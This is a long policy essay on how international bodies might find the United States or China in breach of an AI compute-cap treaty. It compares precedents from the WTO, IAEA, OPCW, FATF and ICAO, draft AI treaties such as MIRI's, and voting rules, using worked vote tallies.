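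Nicaragua later put its losses at $370.2 million, but it dropped its claim in 1991, before the court had fixed an amount, and the United States never paid. The political scientist Richard Heydarian argues in The National Interest that Washington complied in the end, because years of diplomatic pressure led it to give Nicaragua an even larger aid package under President Violeta Chamorro. This seems too generous, because Chamorro had defeated the Sandinistas in the 1990 election, so Washington was helping a government it had wanted in power.

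The Philippines' case against China followed a similar course. The Philippines brought it in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for compulsory arbitration of many disputes. China had ratified the convention but refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was about territorial sovereignty, which the tribunal could not decide. China also declined to choose an arbitrator, so the president of another international court appointed one.

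On 12 July 2016, a five-member tribunal unanimously found that China had no legal basis for the historic rights it claimed across most of the South China Sea, and that it had violated the Philippines' rights in Philippine waters. The tribunal ruled on rights to the water and seabed but did not decide who owned the reefs. Fortune (2016) called this the first time an international legal body had effectively rejected China's claims there. China's foreign ministry immediately published a detailed rebuttal.

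China still has not accepted the award. After President Rodrigo Duterte put the ruling aside and visited Beijing in October 2016, China let Filipino fishermen back into the area around Scarborough Shoal, which it had closed to them in 2012. This concession to a friendlier president did not last. China finished building military bases on reefs it had enlarged, and in recent years its coast guard has repeatedly fired water cannon at Philippine vessels. In September 2025 Beijing declared a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, treating its control of the shoal as settled.

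Still, China clearly thought the award could hurt it. China-US Focus described a "diplomatic blitz" that began before the tribunal ruled, in which China recruited friendly states such as Russia and Cambodia and tried to limit public calls for compliance. Other governments still cite the award as a legal argument when they send warships through the area, but it gave China's opponents no way to force anyone off a reef.

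### Trade rulings have a much better record

Governments have less at stake in WTO disputes than in a war, but the WTO has ruled on far more complaints by governments against great powers than any other international body. By October 2021, other members had brought 156 cases against the United States and 47 against China, according to Zhou's *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*. Kucik's *The Crisis in Geneva*, which compiled 25 years of disputes, found that the United States, the strongest member, lost almost as often as the average member (89% of its disputes, compared with 92% for all members).

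Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a losing state could block a ruling because adopting it required consensus. Brewster and Chilton's *Supplying Compliance* recounts that the United States was among the main advocates of removing that power, because it wanted to be able to threaten sanctions against other countries that broke the rules. European governments and Japan agreed in return for an end to the United States judging and punishing them on its own. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

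A losing state can keep the illegal measure and let injured states impose penalties, up to a limit the WTO sets. How often states comply instead depends on how one counts. Zhou examined 27 completed cases against China, 15 settled and 12 litigated. China fully implemented 11 of the 12 rulings. The exception was a case on publications and audiovisual products, where China opened up imports of books and recordings but not films, and gave American studios greater access to its market as compensation. Zhou considers this China's only major failure in the 27 cases, although no details of any policy change are public for two of the settlements.

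China's compliance was real, though often narrow. In a case over car parts, for instance, the WTO adopted a ruling in January 2009 against a special 25% charge on imported kits, and China had repealed the charge by the end of August (Lester and Zhu 2018, *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It*). China also complied in a harder case over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It dominates their supply, and it defended its export duties and quotas as a way to conserve a finite resource. After losing in 2014, it removed them the next year, complying with a WTO rule that Zhou considers unreasonably rigid.

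Zhou attributes this record to more than respect for law. China cared about its reputation, and several rulings required changes that its economic reformers already favoured. For example, the rare-earth limits no longer fitted China's plans for the industry, and it found other ways to pursue conservation. A high compliance rate therefore overstates how much the WTO made China do against its will.

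Zhou judges China's record better than those of the system's other main users, including the United States. The United States did obey the ruling on steel. President George W. Bush had imposed tariffs of up to 30% in March 2002, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union had prepared penalties on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the tariffs in early December.

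He could do that without Congress. Using a data set of American responses to WTO complaints, Brewster and Chilton compared cases that the executive branch could resolve with cases that needed a new law. The need for Congress to act lowered the likelihood of compliance and lengthened the delay more than any other factor they measured, after they controlled for the importance of the affected industry and the characteristics of the complaining state. For example, when the WTO ruled in 2000 that an American tax break for exporters was an illegal subsidy, Congress took until 2004 to repeal it.

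In other cases the United States paid a settlement or refused to comply. It gave Brazil hundreds of millions of dollars to settle a dispute over cotton subsidies instead of ending them on the WTO's terms. In 2005, Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, won a case over American restrictions on online gambling. The United States never changed the law, and Antigua's permission to impose penalties was worth little because it imports so little from the United States. The European Union had a much better prospect of enforcing its victory in the steel dispute. Peritz, in *Book and WTO Dispute Data*, nonetheless concludes that international economic courts are effective at promoting cooperation, and the overall record supports her.

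For AI, the timing of compliance is more troubling than the rate. The WTO generally asks a state to stop breaking the rules and does not make it pay for harm already done. By Zhou's account, China's duties on American chicken lasted from 2010 to 2018, and its duties on American cars lasted two years. Ending a tariff late still gives the complainant most of what it wanted. But the training run in the data-centre case took 120 days, after which the government would have the model and an order to stop training would be useless. The board would need the power to order the government to delete the model or stop using it, and a way to check that no copies survived.

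### Low marks from technical assessors

Some bodies criticise great powers routinely because their member states have agreed that every member will be rated. The FATF, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, sends assessors to each member and rates its compliance with 40 recommendations. In 2016 it rated the United States "non-compliant" with the recommendation on company ownership, because people could set up American companies without telling the government who really owned them. China got the same rating on that recommendation in 2019.

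Despite their similar name, these grades are not findings of noncompliance, because the FATF's recommendations are not treaty obligations and neither country had broken a legal promise. The FATF works by consensus, and both countries are members. They still allowed embarrassing reports about themselves to be published, probably because the same procedure covers everyone and a single bad mark triggers no penalty.

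The marks contributed to some change, though the American and Chinese governments also had their own reasons to want information about who owns companies, including tax collection and fighting crime. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, requiring most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and the FATF raised the American grade to "largely compliant" in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting, which removed most of what had earned the higher grade. China introduced its own reporting requirement in November 2024.

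ICAO's staff have a comparable tool, a "significant safety concern", which warns other countries that a state is not properly overseeing its airlines. They issued one about Russia in mid-2022. After Western sanctions ended the leases on hundreds of foreign-owned airliners, Russia had registered them itself while they were still registered in Bermuda and Ireland. The Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once, since each might assume the other was checking it.

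No government voted on ICAO's warning. Russia kept flying the aircraft, mostly at home and to friendly countries. From 2023 it paid Western owners for many of them, which resolved part of the problem, but lawsuits and the risk of losing aircraft abroad explain the payments better than the warning does. The European Union had already banned 21 Russian airlines in April 2022 over the same practice, so the warning's own effect is hard to judge.

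An AI secretariat could issue grades like these without asking a board to accuse anyone. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of the FATF's Risk Group, proposes that the two countries agree on early-warning indicators, such as unusual increases in computing power or a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Under her plan, specified development steps would slow or pause when the indicators showed danger approaching. Inspectors could plausibly rate both countries on these indicators every year. But if a low rating automatically forced a pause, the rated governments would fight it as hard as a formal finding, and the relatively calm response to FATF ratings would be a poor guide to how they would react.

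### Do great powers ignore such verdicts?

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view the day before the South China Sea award. *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (Allison, 2016) predicted that Beijing would follow well-established precedent by ignoring the ruling. Allison argued, as quoted in The National Interest, that none of the Security Council's five permanent members have ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in their view, "infringed their sovereignty or national security interests".

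The title makes a broader claim than that sentence, and the WTO record refutes the broader claim. China and the United States have both changed laws and dropped tariffs because of rulings against them. The sentence is much harder to refute, because the United States rejected the judgment on Nicaragua, China rejected the award on the South China Sea, and Russia refuses to recognise the decision on MH17.

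Allison and Heydarian differ on whether Russia complied with an international tribunal in the *Arctic Sunrise* case. In September 2013 Russia seized the ship, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace vessel, and detained its crew after a protest at an oil platform. The Netherlands went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ordered Russia to release the ship and crew on payment of a bond. Russia refused to take part in the proceedings. Allison, in an essay reprinted by DefenceTalk, used the case as an example of a great power defying a court. Heydarian counts it as informal compliance because Russia's parliament passed an amnesty that freed the crew, and Russia later released the ship.

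Heydarian's argument is slightly stronger. The amnesty came a month after the order, but it also came shortly before the Winter Olympics in Sochi and covered many other prisoners. In 2019, after both men had written, Russia paid the Netherlands €2.7 million to settle the case, about half of what arbitrators had awarded. This is stronger evidence for Heydarian's view, because a state that was simply ignoring the verdict would have paid nothing. But a protest ship is a small matter for a nuclear power, and Allison could answer that Russia no longer saw any important interest at stake.

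That answer shows the weakness in his claim, because the accused government decides what counts as its national security. Whenever a great power complies, one can say it didn't really think its security was involved. Inquirer's *Do great powers comply with arbitral rulings?* proposes a cleaner test based on how nuclear-armed states respond to rulings won by militarily weak states without nuclear weapons. Nicaragua, the Philippines and Antigua all won rulings but got little from them, even though Antigua's dispute had nothing to do with defence. Perhaps great powers ignore opponents who cannot hurt them, whatever the subject.

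Steel gives the clearest evidence that a national security justification also affects compliance. In 2003 the United States obeyed a ruling against its steel tariffs. In 2018 it imposed new ones on grounds of national security, and WTO panels rejected that justification in December 2022. The American government replied that the WTO had no authority to review its security decisions. It kept the tariffs and appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of its members. The United States was not facing only weak opponents, since the European Union and China had imposed tariffs on American goods in 2018.

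China has moved in the same direction on rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them, citing national security. The licences differ from the duties and quotas China abolished in 2015, but they give Beijing similar control over who gets the metals. No WTO panel has ruled on the licences.

An AI finding would fall on the national security side of this line. Washington already justifies its chip export controls on national security grounds, and the two governments' new incident channel covers threats to national security. Either government could say that it alone should decide how a compute cap applies to its own data centres. Allison's narrower claim is therefore a reasonable forecast of how a government would first respond to an AI finding. It is a worse guide to whether anyone could make the finding, since the body went ahead in all of these cases.

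### What the successful findings share

The bodies that found against great powers used authority those powers had accepted earlier, usually when they expected to be the ones complaining. The United States wanted a WTO that could bind Europe and Japan. China accepted compulsory arbitration when it ratified the Law of the Sea convention in 1996, long before the Philippines sued. Once a case began, the accused could not vote it down or stop it by boycotting the hearings. An AI treaty would have to settle these rules before anybody knew which country would be accused first, because afterwards that country would have every reason to refuse them.

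These advantages did not make states obey, since the court that ruled for Nicaragua had them too. The rulings that great powers did carry out required a specific step that the government could take quickly, such as lifting a tariff, without admitting wrongdoing. When Bush lifted his steel tariffs, he announced that they had achieved their purpose. The winners could also penalize the loser without going through the Security Council, and the loser had reasons to keep the system working. By 2021 the United States had brought 124 WTO complaints of its own, and China had brought 22.

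An AI agreement could copy some of this. In the data-centre case, the board could order the government to take one model out of service by a fixed date, and the treaty could authorise the other parties in advance to withhold chips or market access if the government did not comply. A US president might be able to comply without Congress if the law implementing the treaty gave him that power. Giving both countries a reason to keep the system is harder. WTO members have thousands of products to argue about and expect to win some cases, whereas a cap on AI training might produce one serious dispute in a decade, over a model the accused government considers too valuable to give up.

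## What do draft AI agreements say about a violation by the United States or China?

Probably the most detailed draft treaty on advanced AI would let the United States or China block any finding against itself. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote its fifteen articles, each with a commentary, for a coalition led by the two countries, and published them in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Neither government has adopted this draft or any rival. In a conference version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) conceded that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

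The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the cap in the data-centre case, and requires advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The data centre's chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two hours and twenty minutes. The government's defence that it had trained two separate models would fail, because each run alone would be 620 times the limit. Some body would still have to declare that the government broke the treaty.

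### A council of two

Article III creates a secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body, and an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and each member can also veto the secretariat's decisions. The council appoints and can recall the Director-General, and its members pay for the regular budget.

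Suppose the data centre is in China and the United States suspects it of an illegal run. Under Article XI, the United States notifies China, the Director-General and the council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, during which the chips could perform about 50 times the banned number of operations. If the United States is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the council to adjudicate and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Article X requires consensus in the council for that visit, so China can refuse it. If China agrees, it must open the site within 24 hours, and both governments must approve the inspectors.

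The council then decides whether a violation took place. If it finds one, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. Article XI contains no voting rule for finding a violation, so the consensus rule in Article III seems to apply. China could therefore block the finding by objecting, and the United States could do the same if China were the accuser.

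The draft does not define "proactive", so an American lawyer might argue that ruling on a complaint is reactive and needs no consensus. Even then, both members would have to agree, because a majority of a two-member council is both members. If the accused state were barred from voting on its own case, the accuser would be the only judge. A larger council could make majority voting workable, but any amendment to the treaty also needs the council's consensus.

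A finding could still pass, but only if the accused accepted it, as Romania and Libya in effect did at the IAEA. Washington might accept a finding about an American company that had hidden a training run from US regulators. Article IV already obliges a government that discovers an illegal run to halt and report it.

Other countries could complain, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues write that the council "emulates" the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that Board has a veto. They modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default, with an inspection going ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's own council vote to stop it.

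### Permission before training

A government planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first report its code, data and expected compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. If either side refuses, the run cannot start, even though a deadlock over a finding of violation would protect the accused state.

This also simplifies the evidence, because if a run of that size went ahead without two signatures, nobody would need to argue about whether the model was dangerous. But inspectors can refuse permission only for runs they know about. And if the model in an approved run later showed worrying abilities, the secretariat could order a pause, but the state doing the training could veto it as a council member.

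### Acting without a finding

The MIRI draft relies on each government's judgement for contested violations. Under Article X, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort built on their existing intelligence agencies. The secretariat must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Article IX suggests that the two countries could also interview each other's AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

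Article XII then lets a state take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that another state, including a fellow party, is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The state taking action may sabotage the project through a cyber operation, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It does not need a finding from the council.

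The accusing state also would not have to prove what its rival intended, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence. In the data-centre case, credible evidence of a training run above 10^24 FLOP would be enough, even if the government said the model was only for forecasting the weather.

The acting state must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it. The council reviews each action and can penalise one that was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. But the review ends in another council decision, so the state that acted could block a ruling against itself.

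### Why the drafters accepted a veto

Scher and colleagues want decision-making to reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement would work without both the United States and China, and powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. They expect both countries to insist on reaching their own conclusions, and they consider parallel verification the way to reassure both while limiting their autonomy the least. They also value consensus because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure, which matters in a halt that might last decades.

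Another reason the drafters include Protective Actions is that states would probably act against a dangerous project even if the treaty didn't mention it. The drafters prefer to make the threat clear and attach conditions that discourage misuse.

A closely related draft gives no council member a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with MIRI's text and is apparently older. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states, each with one vote. A majority can approve a challenge inspection or decide that a violation took place. If all 15 members voted, eight could find China or the United States in violation over its objection.

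The 15-seat draft also gives the secretariat a larger role in judging violations. It keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it determines that a run violates the treaty. It must then give every party enough information to check that conclusion. In the MIRI draft, only the United States and China are guaranteed all the information.

The 15-seat version is much better at producing a finding, but getting either country to sign it would probably be much harder. An American president would have to ask the Senate to ratify a treaty under which eight other governments could order the United States to give up AI chips.

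### When each side judges alone

There is good precedent for rivals judging each other's compliance. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and the later START treaties made each side responsible for verifying that the other complied. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, citing Russian noncompliance.

Leaving a treaty, however, is a milder remedy than bombing a data centre. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was about the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded in the spring, and under Article XII the state holding the intelligence would decide whether it was credible.

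If the attacker made a mistake, no accepted judge could establish that afterwards. The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the article's conditions. The attacker would claim to have met them, the target would deny it, and each could stop the council from ruling for the other. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and it is hard to see a training run as one.

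Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. But the accused party can prevent a ruling, so the accuser has little reason to wait.

A threat to strike a nuclear-armed rival is also hard to believe. A threat to restart one's own AI development is more credible, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that depends on it. In the model, two countries stop advancing their AI, with one about six months behind the other, and each watches for secret training. A country that detects a breach in time resumes its own work, without needing a ruling from an international body.

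The pause holds only while each country still has time to respond. Installed computing power keeps growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level at which the pause froze AI development. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation requires a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months, so the pause would stop being workable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to 31.8 months. Gan assumes the payoffs and costs, so these figures are only illustrative, but shrinking catch-up times would be a problem for any agreement that let computing power grow. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a US-China pause from 2035 to 2040, would have to hold for 60 months.

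Gan's model is a good argument against a slow board. In Gan's example, a secret project would have caught up in less time than the IAEA Board took to report Iran or the ICAO Council took to rule on flight MH17. A government relying on its own intelligence could respond much sooner, but other states would have no independent reason to believe its accusation.

### Proposals that use other judges

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, which governments have set up to test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper's abstract doesn't include a voting rule for this decision. Membership could matter as much as votes, since the paper's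 list of existing institutes includes an American one but no Chinese one.

Deciding that a model is too dangerous is different from finding that a state broke a promise. A government could obey a pause order without admitting wrongdoing, much as the United States lifted its steel tariffs in 2003 without admitting any. But it could easily dispute the science behind the order. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally consider safety evaluations immature, and that nobody yet knows how to make them both reliable and comprehensive.

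The outcome could then depend on who has the burden of proof. Some researchers would require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", so an inconclusive test would justify a pause. Others expect that officials would have to prove the danger, which would favour the accused. If a government defied an order to pause, someone would still have to find that it had broken the treaty.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions rather than companies or models. An International AI Organization would check whether each country met international standards for overseeing AI. States would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used in the goods' supply chains, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The plan borrows from ICAO and the FATF, both of which have given great powers poor ratings.

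In the data-centre case, the question would be whether the government had supervised the company properly. The government might keep its certificate by punishing the company. If it lost the certificate, it could not veto the trade limits, because each importing country would impose its own.

It is much less certain that those countries would dare to ban uncertified American or Chinese goods. So many products now involve AI that a ban could disrupt a large share of world trade, and many importers depend on the United States and China for AI itself. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a disputed project into its armed forces.

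*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) follows the IAEA more closely. AI chips would produce signed records of how much computing a training run used, and a multilateral body would investigate if records were missing or did not match the declared work. A first breach would bring closer monitoring and an order to fix the problem. If the breach continued, the violator would lose its certification and some of its ability to connect with certified computing systems. Serious or repeated violations would go to a separate enforcement body, and states could respond by imposing export controls and cutting off access to shared computing.

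Those penalties would hurt most countries more than they would hurt the United States or China. Gomes cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Any shared pool would probably consist largely of American machines, so a threat to exclude the United States would be weak.

Gomes would also allow officials to slow chips down remotely, but only if several parties authorised it. A cryptographic lock could enforce that rule by making the chips ignore any instruction without enough signatures. If five governments, including the accused, held keys, the accused could not block an order alone if any three could approve it, but could if all five had to sign. Gomes calls for a multilateral quorum but does not specify its size, which would determine whether the United States or China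 could be penalised.

Other work focuses on the stages before a finding of noncompliance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that limits on frontier AI can allow verification, reporting and independent audits. An auditor could establish how much compute a run used, but a finding of noncompliance also needs a body with authority over the state. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, stops at detection and does not specify a response. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

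The table compares the decisions that each proposal would require.

| Proposal and decision | Who decides | By what vote | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: finding of a violation | Executive Council, initially the United States and China | Consensus | Yes |
| MIRI draft: approval of a monitored training run | American and Chinese inspectors | Both must approve | No, a refusal by either side stops the run |
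| MIRI draft: Protective Action | The state that acts | None | No |
| 15-seat draft: finding of a violation | Executive Council of 15 states | Majority | Not alone |
| Gan's model: restart after a breach | The other country | None | No |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty: pause | Network of AI safety institutes | No rule in the abstract | Only if the network's rules give it a veto |
| Jurisdictional certification: trade limits | Each importing or exporting state, after a certification decision | Each state decides for itself | Not the trade limits |
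| Gomes's escalation: remote limits on chips | Several authorised parties | Quorum of unspecified size | Only if the quorum needs its signature |

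## Which voting rules would let a board find against a major AI power?

A board could find against the United States or China under most rules that give each member one vote and count only the votes cast, but almost never by consensus. If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States could block any finding against itself. Under several other rules, the result would depend on how the treaty treated abstentions and the accused state's own vote.

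### Rules that require support for a finding

The IAEA Board has the least demanding rule, since a finding needs only more yes votes than no votes. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the 41-member Executive Council decides matters of substance by "a two-thirds majority of all its members" under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which means 28 votes. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no. In November 2016 the Council condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons with exactly 28 votes in favour, 4 against and 9 abstentions, so the text would have failed if one supporter had abstained.

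The OPCW's full membership meets as a Conference, which has a different two-thirds rule. If consensus fails, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours to seek agreement, and then two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The votes in favour were 85% of those cast but came from only 45% of the 193 members, so the Council's rule would have blocked the suspension. Such votes are exceptions, and the Council "has generally been guided by the principle of consensus", according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page.

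At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, each member's quota sets its mandatory contribution and, together with some basic votes, its voting power (IMF, 2026). The United States has 16.49% of the votes, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025). Ordinary decisions need half the votes, but some important ones need 85%, and the United States can block those alone because the other members have only 83.51%.

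The IMF has a procedure against a member that breaks its obligations. It may first declare the member ineligible to borrow, and a 70% majority can later suspend the member's voting rights. Expulsion needs a majority of the governors, who must together hold 85% of the votes, according to a table published by the IMF (2016). The table lists no special majority for the first declaration. The other members could therefore declare the United States in breach and suspend its vote. If the breach persisted, they could also expel it, because a suspended member's votes no longer count towards the total. The first penalty, losing the right to borrow, would have little effect on the United States.

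The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, used a double majority. It set emission targets for industrialised countries, known as Annex I parties, and a ten-member enforcement branch judged whether those countries had complied. The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) required the branch to seek consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes cast, as well as majorities among both the members from Annex I countries and the members from other countries. Members had legal experience and served as individuals, and the accused state could not be present while they wrote and adopted the decision.

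That compromise came out of a dispute over the branch's membership. Members of the Umbrella Group, a bloc of mostly non-European industrialised countries, wanted Annex I parties to hold a majority because only they could face the branch's proceedings, according to Climate Action Network (2021). Developing countries won a geographical distribution of seats instead, but the double majority still let the industrialised members block a decision together. The branch did produce findings, including one against Greece in 2008 over its system for counting emissions. It never had to judge the United States, which did not ratify the protocol, or China, which had no target under it.

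A finding is even harder to reach by consensus. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states including Russia and the United States, normally decides only if no state objects. In January 1992 its predecessor adopted an exception for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments, which lets the other states take political steps without the consent of the state concerned. That July the other member states used this rule, often called consensus minus one, to suspend Yugoslavia. It would not have worked against Russia in 2022, because Belarus could have objected on Russia's behalf.

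### Rules under which a finding stands unless members stop it

The WTO requires consensus to reject a ruling rather than to adopt one. A panel, usually of three people, decides a trade dispute and sends its report to a meeting of all members. Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's dispute rules, the members adopt the report within 60 days unless they agree by consensus not to, or one of the parties appeals. This rule, known as reverse consensus, lets the winning party block a rejection on its own, and the members have never rejected a report.

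The WTO's founders did not foresee that a losing state could get around reverse consensus by appealing. An appeal stops adoption of a report until the Appellate Body rules, and that body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The United States appealed after losing on steel, which left the report without legal force. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting a finding stand during an appeal, or by letting the panel's decision take effect if no appeal judges were available.

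The OPCW uses a related rule for challenge inspections. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Council members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Council may refuse only a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision.

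This rule only decides whether inspectors go to the site. After the inspection, the Council considers "[w]hether any non-compliance has occurred", and a finding needs the usual 28 votes. A state therefore needs 31 members to block an inspection, but only 14 who don't vote yes to block a finding. Making inspections harder to block than findings seems sensible for AI too, since an unnecessary visit to a data centre does much less harm than a false verdict. The procedure is largely untested, though, because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

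### One vote under eight rules

Suppose a 35-member AI board votes on whether one of the two countries exceeded the compute cap in the data-centre case. Three IAEA votes give plausible tallies of votes for, votes against and abstentions: 26–2–7 (on Zaporizhzhia in September 2022), 23–3–8 (on referring Iran in September 2026) and 20–4–10 (on Ukraine's power grid in March 2026). The accused country has a seat, and its vote is one of those against.

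The result under a double majority also depends on how the members are divided into blocs. Suppose five major AI suppliers form one bloc and the other 30 members form a second. In the worst case for the finding, every no vote comes from a supplier, and the remaining suppliers all vote yes.

| Rule and example | What a 35-member board would need | 26–2–7 | 23–3–8 | 20–4–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (IAEA Board) | More yes than no votes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
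| Two-thirds of votes cast (OPCW Conference) | At least twice as many yes as no votes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members (OPCW Executive Council) | 24 yes votes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Double majority (Kyoto enforcement branch) | Three-quarters of votes cast and a majority in each bloc | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus (OSCE) | No objections | Fails | Fails | Fails |
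| Consensus minus the accused (OSCE exception) | No objections from anyone else | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reverse consensus (WTO) | At least one member that refuses to reject the panel's finding | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Challenge-inspection rule (OPCW) | Fewer than 27 votes to stop the inspection | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

In the 23–3–8 tally, nearly nine in ten of the votes cast were in favour, but the finding would fall one vote short of two-thirds of all members. The tally adds up to only 34, so one governor did not vote. A vote was also missing from the Board's June 2026 tally, and Associated Press reported that one state could not take part because it was behind on its dues. At the IAEA, an absence like that simply leaves fewer votes to count, but under an all-members rule it would have the same effect as a vote against the finding.

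The double-majority result is less certain than it looks in the table. If one of the three noes in the 23–3–8 vote came from outside the suppliers' bloc, the suppliers would vote 3–2 in favour and the finding would pass. A no from outside the bloc is quite likely, since Niger cast one of the three real noes, according to Arms Control Association. But if the United States and China formed a bloc of their own, the accused could always block the finding with a 1–1 tie, as in the two-member council that MIRI proposes.

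Consensus would have failed even without the accused state's objection, because each tally includes at least one other vote against. The IAEA's record is similar. Among its findings of noncompliance whose votes are on record, only those against Libya in 2004 and North Korea in 2003 passed without a vote against. A major AI power could easily find one other member of a 35-member board to object.

These tallies probably overstate the board's willingness to find against a major AI power. None of the three votes was a finding against a great power, and two concerned attacks in Ukraine that many members had their own reasons to condemn. If the United States were the accused, some allies that voted yes in March 2026 would surely abstain. If eight of the 20 did, the vote would be 12–4–18, which would still pass by simple majority and by two-thirds of votes cast. A finding with 12 votes out of 35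 would be lawful, but the accused could easily present it as the opinion of a minority.

### What recusal would change

Article VIII of the chemical weapons treaty, like the IAEA's rules, lets an accused state vote on a finding against itself. A recusal rule, which would bar the accused from voting on its own case, often makes very little difference when each member has one vote.

Removing one no vote from each of the three tallies changes them to 26–1–7, 23–2–8 and 20–3–10. Every finding that passed by simple majority still passes. Recusal could decide a close vote, such as 12–12, but none of the contested IAEA findings was that close.

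Recusal matters more under the all-members rule, where its effect depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty requires two-thirds of all members, the board still needs 24 votes after the accused steps aside. If it requires two-thirds of members *entitled to vote*, the total falls to 34 and 23 votes are enough.

Some bodies exclude the accuser as well as the accused, as the ICAO Council did when it judged Russia over flight MH17. The accuser would normally vote yes, so excluding both sides would change a 23–3–8 vote to 22–2–8. Two-thirds of the remaining 33 members is 22, so the finding would pass with exactly the votes it needed. Excluding both sides has little downside for the board and makes the result easier to defend, because the state that supplied the satellite pictures would not help decide what they proved.

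A recusal rule would bar China from voting on a finding against itself, but not any governments that depended on Chinese chips or loans. Extending the rule to allies would require a legal definition of an ally, and each side would use that definition to disqualify the other's supporters.

### What happens if computing power sets the votes?

A weighted AI board might allocate votes by computing power, the way the IMF allocates them by quota. Epoch AI estimates, cited by Gomes, that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. If the other 33 board members held the remaining 10%, they would average about 0.3% each, though their shares would be far from equal. Even voting together, they could not outvote China.

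The table shows the share of votes in favour of a finding under the same three tallies. Where the accused does not vote, the percentages are shares of the remaining votes.

| Accused state | Does it vote? | How its rival votes | 26–2–7 | 23–3–8 | 20–4–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, against | China votes yes | 22.6% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
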